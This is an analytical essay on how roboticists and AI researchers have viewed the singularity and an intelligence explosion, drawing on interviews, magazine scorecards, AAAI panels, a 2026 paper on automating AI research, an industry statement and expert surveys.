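Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* describes a reporter's attempt in 2014 to interview academics and robotics professionals about the popular notion of a robot takeover. Four prominent people declined. A fifth, who spoke only on background without being named, said people in the field feared that discussing such topics publicly could hurt their credibility. They also said they thought the topic already had a good enough explanation.

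Direct testimony about reputation is rare, but this is one anonymous person's account of how other people feel. The article gives no reasons for the four refusals and doesn't say how many people the reporter approached. The subject also gave researchers a reason to refuse. The reporter wrote that the public doesn't care about the technical details of robot navigation but is enthralled by a robot with a gun and a mission. Even a roboticist who took the intelligence explosion very seriously might have avoided that interview.

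Most of the people who did speak on the record were not robotics researchers. They included Louis Del Monte, a physicist and author; Frank Tobe, who published a trade journal; Ryan Calo, a law professor; Andra Keay, who ran an industry group; and Jorge Heraud, who ran a farm-robot company. We would expect a list like this if concern for their reputation among academic colleagues kept people quiet, but a reporter whom the big names had turned down would probably have ended up with a similar list whatever their reasons. The speakers also disagreed with one another. Tobe shared Kurzweil's view that machines might outperform the human mind by about 2045, while Heraud thought there was nothing to worry about for a long while.

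### Moravec's colleagues at Carnegie Mellon

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had made his career. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) reports that many people there said they had never before discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Yet many of the older faculty knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, though quite a few had come across similar ideas in science fiction.

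So at least some of Moravec's colleagues had read his forecast that machines would replace humanity and had apparently not talked about it. Ignorance of the forecast can't explain their silence, but they might have found the book embarrassing, wrong, or interesting but irrelevant to their work. The article doesn't include a count of those who agreed with Moravec, so we can't tell from it how widely his colleagues shared his views.

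Geraci also surveyed robot hobbyists, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. The respondents were volunteers, and people read books they disagree with. He thought belief in the singularity was more common among AI researchers than among roboticists, which is close to the premise that roboticists are unusually sceptical. His evidence was a few philosophers' conference sessions and a complaint by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who compared singularity books in computer science departments to pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Geraci's view is an observer's impression, and Lanier was presumably exaggerating.

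Refusing an interview was not necessarily a sign of disbelief or fear, since even Moravec, the best-known believer in the singularity among roboticists, turned Geraci down. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 podcast from Hunger for Wholeness, Geraci recalls an email in which Moravec said he was too busy making it happen to have a conversation. One of Moravec's colleagues suggested turning up at his workplace at 11 p.m., when he would still be there and would talk forever, but Geraci was too polite to try. By then Moravec had left the university for Seegrid, a start-up that designed warehouse robots, according to Geraci's 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements.

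### Broken promises

Historians of AI often trace the field's caution to the funding cuts of the 1970s. The applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which researchers had hoped would connect the two. Some scientists had written to him predicting that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he advised readers to compare such predictions with the field's record. After his report, AI research survived in only a few British universities.

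American funders also cut back in the 1970s. Another slump followed in the late 1980s, when many companies selling expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) failed to deliver what they had promised. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters". It was fairly obvious to anyone applying for a grant that a forecast of superintelligence could be used years later as evidence against the whole field.

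The cuts can at most have reinforced a neglect that already existed. If the memory of them explained the silence, the silence should have begun after 1973 and been deepest in Britain, especially among people who built robots. The timing doesn't fit very well, because academics were neglecting the idea years before Lighthill wrote. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes Good's complaint from the 1960s that people seldom made his point about ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction. The cuts didn't silence everyone either. Moravec published his forecasts five years after the report, and Kevin Warwick, a British professor who worked on robots, warned in a 1997 book that robots would take over, though a few exceptions don't disprove a general tendency.

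It is also hard to separate fear of another AI winter from honest doubt. Automated's *Martial Hebert on Why Self-Driving Cars Took So Long* (2026) features a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who worked on some of the earliest autonomous vehicles and has spent more than 40 years at the Robotics Institute. According to the podcast's summary, the long wait for self-driving cars was due to wrong expectations, and the core technology has existed for years. Someone with that experience might avoid bold forecasts because they are bad for funding or because they have often been wrong, and would tell a journalist the same thing in either case. Comparing what the same researchers said before and during a boom would help, because fear for funding should fade when money is plentiful, whereas a lesson about forecasting should last.

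### Science fiction and religion

Good's complaint suggests that researchers also neglected the singularity because respectable scientists did not want to sound like science-fiction writers. Moravec's 1978 article appeared in *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine. In an interview with the website TheoFantastique, Robert Geraci complained that people commonly dismiss science fiction as something for little boys. He was defending it as research material for scholars of religion, so his remark shows a general prejudice and not what roboticists in particular thought.

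The resemblance to religion may have been more damaging. Geraci calls the ideas that Moravec developed and Kurzweil popularised "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, believers separate mind from body, feel trapped by the body's limits, and expect people to enter a glorious new world in a new form. For Moravec, this meant uploading human minds into machines. Apocalyptic AI also places a paradise on Earth before the end of biological life, much as some Christians expect Jesus to reign for a thousand years before the world is destroyed.

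Most of these parallels concern immortality and uploading. Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, requires neither. A roboticist who dismissed all these ideas as religion could easily have rejected the loop without considering it separately. Kurzweil made this more likely by calling his project a "spiritual quest", as Geraci notes.

Geraci's argument from the singularity's resemblance to religious apocalypse is weak. In the CenSAMM essay he says that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, so we have reason to doubt the latest ones. But he concedes that technological progress, unlike a prophet's dream, can be measured. Whether AI can improve AI depends on how research works, and a similarity to the Book of Revelation is no evidence about that. His other objections, that exponential growth can't last and that forecasters ignore economic limits, are better because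 they address the mechanism.

If bad associations caused the neglect, the same argument should get a better hearing from a more respectable source. Something like this happened in philosophy. Chalmers offered no evidence for his guess that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, but his own paper became a rough test of it. He was already a prominent philosopher in 2010, when he set the argument out as numbered premises in an academic journal. The resulting symposium drew 26 contributions, according to his reply to it. The original article has since been cited 427 times. According to the abstract of a later version, it encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously, though Chalmers has an obvious interest in that description.

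The basic argument had hardly changed since 1965, so this is some evidence that presentation and status matter. It isn't conclusive, because the journal had solicited many of the commentaries, and philosophers can discuss an idea at length while rejecting it. A respectable publisher also did less for Moravec. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* and *The New Yorker* reviewed it fairly well, but almost nobody took it seriously, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him. The article's writer suspects that readers balked because Moravec's curve kept rising past human intelligence, to machines that redesign themselves, take over the economy and have a trillion fingers. Readers could find that implausible without worrying about their reputations.

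### Nobody's job

A simpler explanation is that long-range questions about AI were nobody's job. A researcher studying how a robot grips a cup gets funding, publications and students for improving the grip, but not for thinking about the fate of humanity, even if the researcher considers that question important. If this explains the silence, researchers who believe in the singularity should be nearly as quiet as sceptics, and most of the discussion should come from people who have unusual jobs or were specially invited to contribute.

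Both predictions fit the record reasonably well. Moravec preferred building warehouse robots to talking about the future, although he had already published his views in books. Chalmers became interested in these ideas as a student and first heard the word "singularity" in 1997, but he says an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think further about them. The exceptions to academic neglect that he mentions include the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford existed to study such questions.

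The Carnegie Mellon visit also fits this explanation. Geraci points out that ideas about uploading minds have nothing to do with building a firefighting robot or a six-legged educational one. People can work together for years without discussing a subject that never affects a design decision. The anonymous source's remark to Business Insider, that the topic already had a good enough explanation, seems to reflect this lack of practical relevance more than fear.

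Specialisation does not rule out disagreement, because people make time for things they think are urgent. A roboticist who expected superintelligence within ten years would probably mention it to colleagues, even if it had no bearing on their own work. The lack of conversation therefore suggests that most of the people Geraci met did not expect anything so dramatic soon. But they could have absorbed that view from their colleagues without examining the arguments. Their opinion would then be sincere but not very informative, and a hundred people who held it would not provide a hundred independent judgements.

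The division of labour also does not explain why some researchers mock the idea. Thinking that a subject belongs to another field is no reason to ridicule it, so the obvious explanation for essays like Brooks's is that he thinks the idea is wrong.

### Regulation and lost support

Roboticists may also have feared that talk of danger would frighten governments into restricting their work, or make companies and the public withdraw support. If so, those with the most to lose would be likely to play down the risks and oppose regulation. They would still be happy to promise benefits, because only talk of the singularity's dangers would threaten them.

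There is very little direct evidence for this. The anonymous source in 2014 mentioned credibility, not regulation. Several of the people who spoke on the record wanted more oversight, including some with ties to the industry. Tobe told Business Insider that it was time to set limits and guidelines for future robots. He wanted people to choose between a "Superman" with exponentially improving powers and a "valet" under human control, and he preferred the valet. Calo had recently called for regulation of what robots can do, and Keay wanted more attention to changing economic and ethical boundaries. But these people had agreed to discuss a robot takeover, so they were probably less worried about the consequences than those who refused.

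Tobe suspected that defence departments and industry lobbyists would push governments towards Superman, but this was an accusation about other people's motives, and he gave no examples. Internal emails or confidential interviews could show whether anyone hid their concerns in order to avoid regulation. Public reassurances can't show this, because a roboticist who sincerely thinks superintelligence is centuries away would also tell the government not to worry.

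One case from a neighbouring field suggests that the fear would have been exaggerated. When the US Congress debated a nanotechnology bill in 2003, it invited Kurzweil to speak in favour. According to Geraci, worries about human cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines came up in the debate and entered the bill's final text, but Congress still doubled its spending on nanotechnology research. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with the increase, but this is hard to verify because nanotechnology had many other supporters. Roboticists could still have feared a backlash, since people often overestimate how badly others will react.

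### What believers gain

Critics of the singularity make the opposite charge, that predicting it brings in money. In a 2011 blog post headed *worst news in robotics...ever*, Geraci complained that most robotics and AI researchers who address the public promise a magical world "and then pass a tin cup". He wanted more roboticists to speak up so that the public would hear other views. If the cautious ones don't speak publicly, the enthusiasts will seem to represent the field.

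The enthusiasts did attract money and attention. Google and several entrepreneurs funded Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found at a NASA research park in California. Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, and that it also ran ten-day courses for executives. Oxford University Press's web page for Geraci's book about these ideas says that they influenced the National Science Foundation and helped make robotics and AI research a priority. The publisher has an interest in promoting the book, but if the claim is even partly right, roboticists who had no interest in the singularity may have benefited from other people's belief in it.

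Newer critics make the same accusation against people who warn of catastrophe. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue that talk of danger is a way to advertise AI's power. In their view, it helps Elon Musk and Sam Altman attract investment and helps others raise money for research centres. They sum this up as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." The science writer Adam Becker similarly argues that predictions of doom and of salvation serve the same interests. Investors value a company by what they expect it to earn, so one that might soon automate most work can justify a far higher price than one that sells a useful chatbot.

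The journalist Karen Hao sees sincere belief as well as money behind claims about AI's future. In Scientific American's *Inside the Empire of AI*, she describes a "quasi-religious" idea that AI development will produce a kind of god that either solves humanity's problems or damns it. If she is right, many people who profit from the idea also believe it, so exposing their financial interest wouldn't show that they are lying.

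The charge that people predict superintelligence because it pays fits some believers better than others. It doesn't fit Good, Vinge or Chalmers, who all gained some attention but had no AI company to promote. It doesn't fit Moravec either. He did have a company, but its customers were warehouse managers who wanted reliable robots, and a book about the end of human dominance was unlikely to help sales. Nor does it fit Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

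Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, argues more broadly that any argument between experts about AI is also a fight over money and influence. He draws on Benjamin Wilson's history of nuclear-age scientists, and on a reviewer's point that policymakers had to rely on experts' speculation because countries so rarely used nuclear weapons. He expects the same with digital technology, and worries that speculative harms will distract people from visible ones. The comparison explains why a forecaster can become influential without being right. But his argument applies to sceptics too. Critics of AI hype sell books and compete for research money, and a roboticist whose company sells carefully engineered machines benefits if customers doubt that a general-purpose robot will soon replace those machines.

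The AI and robotics industries also have different incentives. An AI company can raise money by saying that its next model may change everything, because investors are buying a share of future profits. A robot maker has to sell a machine that works now, and a customer who expects a much better one soon has a reason to wait. We should therefore expect AI executives to talk about the singularity more than robotics executives do, even if both groups privately think it equally likely.

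## Magazine scorecards, professional panels and signed statements

A roboticist's signature on a public statement shows that at least one roboticist held the view, but not what share of the profession agreed. How well each group of experts represents the profession depends on whom the organisers approached and who declined.

### Spectrum's scorecard of 2008

IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special report on the singularity included *Who's who in the singularity*, a two-page chart by Paul Wallich. Nanowerk describes the chart as a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics" in its contents list for the issue.

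One blogger thought the chart was a bright spot in a poor special report, but Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, complained about his entry. Wallich had coloured him green, for a "true believer" who thinks the singularity will happen within 30 years. Yet his entry also correctly listed his estimate that superintelligence had less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. Bostrom also rejected the "central argument" attributed to him, that people would kick themselves for not having brought the singularity about sooner.

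The colour and the quotation don't strictly contradict each other, since someone could put the chance at 45 per cent by 2033 and 55 per cent by 2038, thirty years after 2008. But Bostrom hadn't said that, and "true believer" is a strange label for anyone so close to even odds. A chart with one colour per person can't show degrees of belief. If it misrepresented someone who had given a number, it could easily have misrepresented people who had spoken more vaguely.

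Spectrum also asked ten technology figures what they thought of the singularity. Their answers, which appear in Andy Ross's abridged copy of the special report, are more useful than a colour because readers can judge the wording for themselves. None of the ten was a roboticist. Five of the researchers who wrote articles for the issue also took a position, including Brooks. The 15 people divide roughly like this:

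| Field | Accept it or find it plausible | Doubt or reject it | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | – | Brooks | – |
| Computing | Bell, Fruchterman, Vinge | Hawkins, Moore, Rodgers | Hahn |
| Neuroscience | – | Koch, Tononi | – |
| Psychology and cognitive science | – | Hofstadter, Pinker | – |
| Philosophy | – | Nordmann | – |
| Other | Casti | – | Dyson |

Doubters in the table outnumber believers by nine to four, but each field has few people, with only one each in robotics and philosophy. Every neuroscientist and psychologist was doubtful too, so the table is no evidence that roboticists were unusual. The science journalist John Horgan quoted more neuroscientists in his article. Wolf Singer told him that an imminent singularity was science fiction, and Steven Rose was harsher about uploading minds. But Horgan was arguing against the singularity and chose whom to quote.

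The columns also don't show what people disagreed about. John Casti, who builds computer simulations of complex human systems, thought the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and said his only real question was how long it would take. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought it might happen someday, though probably not in the next couple of centuries. The two may disagree only about the date. Jeff Hawkins is in the same column as Hofstadter for a different reason. He expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon, but flatly denied that they would set off runaway growth.

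Several of the others meant something different by "singularity". Jim Fruchterman, who had worked on machines that read printed text, called the theory plausible but meant only a major change in the rate of technological progress. The investor Esther Dyson was interested in a singularity that would come from biology.

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, gave the reason for doubt that one might expect from a roboticist. He said that human evolution had involved much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate one's fingers, and he couldn't see machines closing that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people. He admitted that he didn't know why he felt this way. Since he allowed that machines might surpass people intellectually, which an intelligence explosion would require, his objection is to robots replacing people and not to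 AI improving AI.

Other doubters gave weaker arguments. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life and said we would have seen it by now. This makes little sense for an event its supporters expect in the future. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and listed domed cities and jet-pack commuting among the failed predictions of his childhood. His examples are a good reason to demand evidence, but they don't address Good's feedback loop.

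Zorpette, a Spectrum editor, wrote that, with a few exceptions, the people invited to contribute to the magazine's special report had not publicly embraced or rejected the singularity. Choosing such people was a sensible way to get a fresh discussion, but it excluded most of those who had thought about the subject long enough to have a public position. He also wrote in his introduction that the emperor had no clothes. He was mainly attacking the hope of living forever as an uploaded mind, and an engineer who read only the introduction could have concluded that this was what the singularity meant. Someone in an online debate later cited the special report in place of a poll of scientists and remembered its opinions as almost evenly divided, but acknowledged that the editor's hostility might have biased the report.

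### Spectrum asks again in 2017

Nine years later the magazine asked another group when computers would be as capable as the brain and whether they had any qualms about it. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) names ten people, and again the only roboticist was Brooks. Lucien Crowder (2017), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that their beliefs "come in all over the lot". The main forecasts were:

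- **Ray Kurzweil:** by 2029.
- **Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher:** soon.
- **Nick Bostrom:** a small number of decades is credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.
- **Gary Marcus, psychologist:** perhaps 20 to 50 years.
- **Martine Rothblatt, transhumanist:** in the twenty-first century.
- **Robin Hanson, economist:** within a century or so if people learn to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if not.
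- **Rodney Brooks:** well over 100 years, maybe many hundred.

Part of this spread arises because the respondents interpreted the question differently. Schmidhuber was talking about raw computing power, which had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. Marcus meant the ability to read, understand and reason about new situations. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, gave no date and thought machines might lack caring and empathy for a long time. Brooks rewrote the question to be about computers or robots recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. Schmidhuber's and Brooks's forecasts can both be right, because a machine could meet Schmidhuber's standard without meeting Brooks's.

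Brooks had sounded less certain in 2008, when he thought a machine with his four childlike abilities could take 10 years or 100. But his 2017 answer also required consciousness, so he may have been predicting something harder rather than changing his mind. He expected even a dog's level of intelligence and consciousness to take 50 to 100 years.

Hanson's forecast is the most useful to compare with Brooks's. Without brain emulation, Hanson expected to wait about as long as Brooks did, and he is an economist, so people can arrive at such a late date without having struggled with robots. Brooks had no qualms because he thought the world would have changed beyond anyone's imagination in 100 years, which made worrying pointless. Hanson, however, thought the economy might double every month once machines could do almost every job, and said that anyone without qualms about a change that big wasn't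 paying attention.

So predicting a late date does not by itself make someone indifferent, and some people who predicted early dates were not worried. Rothblatt expected computers as capable as brains this century but had no qualms, because she thought people would buy friendly machines and refuse to buy dangerous ones.

### The AI society's panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. According to AAAI's terms of reference, the panel was to study "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the subject and consider whether AI research needed guidelines.

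After months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The location was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, saw the two situations as very different because the biologists had faced sudden advances and had recently paused their research. AI had progressed gradually, and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

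One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the singularity, while the others covered short-term problems and legal and ethical questions. Its members read earlier writings on an intelligence explosion, which Horvitz and Selman described as computers beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves. The two chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

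Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, so that people could better judge how likely and risky each was. This fits awkwardly with the advice to reassure the public, because researchers had little basis for calling the event improbable if they hadn't yet defined it properly. Different members probably wanted different things, which the phrase "overall skepticism" doesn't show, and Horvitz and Selman gave no vote count.

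They also gave no real argument against an intelligence explosion. The subgroup recommended explaining to outsiders why scientists were comfortable, but the interim report contains little explanation beyond the remark about disappointing progress. One critic complained online that he had not yet found anything from the panel that justified its position. The complaint is fair, because readers of the report can't check whether these distinguished researchers had good reasons for their scepticism.

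*Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reached people who took the singularity more seriously. Springer included it in a book on singularity hypotheses, along with a commentary whose writer treated the singularity as a real prospect. The commentator thought that better tools for collaboration between people and machines were the most important way to get a good outcome. The commentator also thought the singularity differed from climate change because it was only partly about avoiding disaster and more and more people would join the effort for happy reasons.

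A professional panel like this is better evidence of a field's views than a petition. Horvitz picked its members before they had reached any joint conclusion, whereas people sign a petition because they already agree with it. He could still have favoured colleagues with moderate opinions, and the panel's leading researchers may have thought differently from the rest of the field. But the panel suggests that scepticism was respectable among prominent AI researchers in 2009, and probably common.

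Roboticists were a minority on the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. At least three were well-known roboticists: Sebastian Thrun, whose team won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars, and Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone, who both worked on robot soccer. A looser definition would add Andrew Ng, who had trained helicopters to fly themselves, and Alan Mackworth, who had proposed soccer as a challenge for robots. Roboticists therefore made up between 12 and 20 per cent of the panel. Most of the others were AI researchers who worked on software, so robotics can't be the main reason for the panel's scepticism.

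### How opinion moved after the panel

About five years later, Selman described the panel's mood again in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk. He recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the researchers had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

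Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. Perception is one of the abilities that Moravec's paradox describes as hard for machines, so its improvement gave researchers direct evidence that fairly quick progress on such a problem was possible. Roboticists depend on perception more than most AI researchers do, so they should have noticed. But a robot that can recognise a cup still has to pick it up, and better vision helped much less with that. Selman's "good fraction" was an impression from conversations with colleagues, and he didn't separate roboticists from the rest.

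Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project of that name, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, to the 2008–09 panel. Sceptics had therefore helped to start an institution for studying the long-term future. If a person can take an idea seriously without believing it, at least some of them took the singularity seriously.

### The panel of 2025

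AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2024, this time under Francesca Rossi. Its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) has separate chapters on AGI, on embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) and on the gap between public perceptions of AI and reality. The Decoder reports that 24 experienced researchers worked on 17 topics and that 475 people answered an accompanying survey, 67 per cent of them from universities and 53 per cent from North America. According to the AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij, 19 per cent of respondents worked for companies.

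The survey's best-known result is that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot presented this as growing scepticism about adding more data and computing power, and quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, on the vast investments in scaling.

This result is weaker evidence of scepticism about the singularity than it first appears, because someone could doubt current methods and still expect a better one within five years. A believer in an intelligence explosion could even argue that scaling would lead to AGI indirectly, by making current systems good enough at AI research to discover that better method. A single survey also can't show that scepticism was growing, because that requires asking the same question at least twice.

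Respondents also had to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Van der Weij reports that 77 per cent chose the second option and 23 per cent the first. The answers show respondents' priorities but not what they expected, because people could have chosen the second option if they considered AGI dangerous, thought it a fantasy, or wanted useful products sooner.

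The published figures divide respondents by employer and region, so they can't show whether roboticists were more doubtful than others. But a roboticist, Brooks, did chair the report's chapter on perception and reality, according to Inside Telecom's *We're Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say*, which describes the contributors as deeply worried that hype was distorting public opinion and research. Brooks had been writing about AI hype for years, so AAAI presumably knew his views when it gave him the chapter. The choice shows that the society's leaders respected his view, but it is little evidence of how many roboticists shared it.

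In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced a series of video debates between people who had worked on the report. The organisers made AGI the first topic.

### The paper of September 2026

In September 2026, Horvitz was one of 22 authors who argued that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines this as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition doesn't require infinite growth or a mind incomprehensible to humans. The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and error. Sheila McIlraith, who served with Horvitz on the 2008–09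 panel, was also an author.

The evidence had changed greatly in the meantime. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman could point to researchers' disappointment with the field's progress. In 2026, Chan and colleagues reported Anthropic's figures, in which AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest, by extending recent trends, that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

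Their argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research also doubles the workforce. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes exactly as long as the last one and progress stays steady.

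If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows about 2.8-fold instead of twofold, so the next doubling takes about 70 per cent as long, and the one after that is quicker still. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the explosion dies out. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which fall between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, with no other obstacles, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

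The paper acknowledges that little data supports these estimates. A software explosion also faces several obstacles, the most serious being the computing power needed for experiments. If each experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible, because a larger AI workforce would be waiting for the same chips. This obstacle largely disappears if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but the paper leaves open whether they can. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, could also set a limit.

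Chan and colleagues accept much of what sceptical roboticists say about the physical world, so a roboticist could fully agree with Brooks on hands and factories and still sign their paper. They write that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. They expect AI research to be automated before most other work, largely because it happens on computers.

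None of the 22 authors lists a robotics laboratory as an affiliation. Most work in AI, and the others include an economist, a philosopher and several policy researchers. Jeff Clune is a borderline case because he has published on legged robots that learn to walk again after damage, but he is better known for other AI research. The lack of roboticists is only weak evidence that they disagree with the paper, because people writing about AI research and government policy would look for co-authors in those fields.

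The paper's co-authors all agreed with it, so it doesn't show that the 2009 panel as a whole reversed its verdict. The other 23 panel members may have changed their minds, stayed sceptical or never been asked. Horvitz had reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion in 2009 but now considered it plausible enough to demand urgent preparation. The 2009 report doesn't record McIlraith's own opinion, so she may not have changed hers at all.

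### Pacing the Frontier

Two months earlier, employees of the leading AI companies had signed a statement with a similar message, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which carries 1,171 signatures. The signatories write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that AI's abilities will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is very close to the usual definition of the technological singularity, although the statement never uses the term.

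The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to slow down, because no company or country wants to do so alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Vinge described the same competitive pressure in 1993 and thought it would make a ban useless, but the signatories hope that coordination can overcome it.

The 1,171 people who signed the request support preparing for fast progress, but some of them may consider an intelligence explosion fairly unlikely. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI is going to be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish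 common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

The total also has to be compared with the number of people who could have signed. Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at the frontier companies in the thousands, so 1,171 would be a large share if all the signatories were researchers, but the statement was open to other employees as well. The statement and the September paper are not independent evidence either, because Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta and Berkeley put their names to both.

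The signatories' motives are hard to judge. Warnings can help AI companies attract investors, but a system for slowing down AI development could cost the signatories a great deal of money, so simple self-promotion is a poor explanation. Speaking out had also become less of a risk to a researcher's reputation. In 2014, prominent scientists declined to discuss a robot takeover with a journalist. By July 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed the statement. Some employees might have found it awkward to refuse once their boss had signed.

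At least two of the first 20 people on the list have a background in robotics. Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Google, earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and then studied how robots interact with people. Wojciech Zaremba used to lead OpenAI's robotics team, which trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Like Moravec, they are counterexamples to the idea that experience with robots makes people dismiss rapid AI progress.

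But neither was working mainly on robots when they signed. Roboticists who expect software to transform the world have more reason to move to a frontier AI company than those who doubt it do. Those who remain in robotics may therefore be more sceptical on average, even if building robots has never changed anyone's mind.

Most roboticists could not sign the statement because it was only for employees of frontier AI companies. A professor who designs robot hands or an engineer at a warehouse-robot firm was not eligible. However, Google has both roboticists and language-model researchers, and all of them could sign. Comparing the share of each group that signed would be a much fairer test than counting the roboticists on the list, though it would still miss people who agreed with the statement but preferred not to sign.

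## Surveys that compare roboticists with other groups

Few surveys record whether their respondents build robots. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2017), sampled roboticists separately and is the most direct known test of whether they are more sceptical than other experts. He found hardly any difference, with the median robotics expert expecting an even chance of human-level AI by 2065 and the median AI expert by 2061.

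### Who answered in 2017

The 101 robotics experts either were fellows (a senior honour) of the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society or had published at the 2016 ICRA conference. The 200 AI experts had published at one of two leading AI conferences, AAAI in 2015 or IJCAI in 2011. The third group was 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news.

Walsh sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied, and ended up with 101 responses. He doesn't say how many questionnaires he sent to either the roboticists or the AI experts, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Stopping at 100 also favours people who answer their email quickly, and the survey took only 17 days.

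Many of the AI experts qualified for the survey through a 2011 conference, before deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition, while the roboticists included people with long and distinguished careers. A difference in age or seniority could have created a gap between the two groups' answers or hidden one.

The questionnaire did have the advantage that seven of its eight questions were about which jobs machines might take over, so a roboticist who thought the singularity was silly had less reason to delete the questionnaire. In the last question, Walsh asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, which he defined as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives each group's median years and the average number of occupations it thought were at risk.

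| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |
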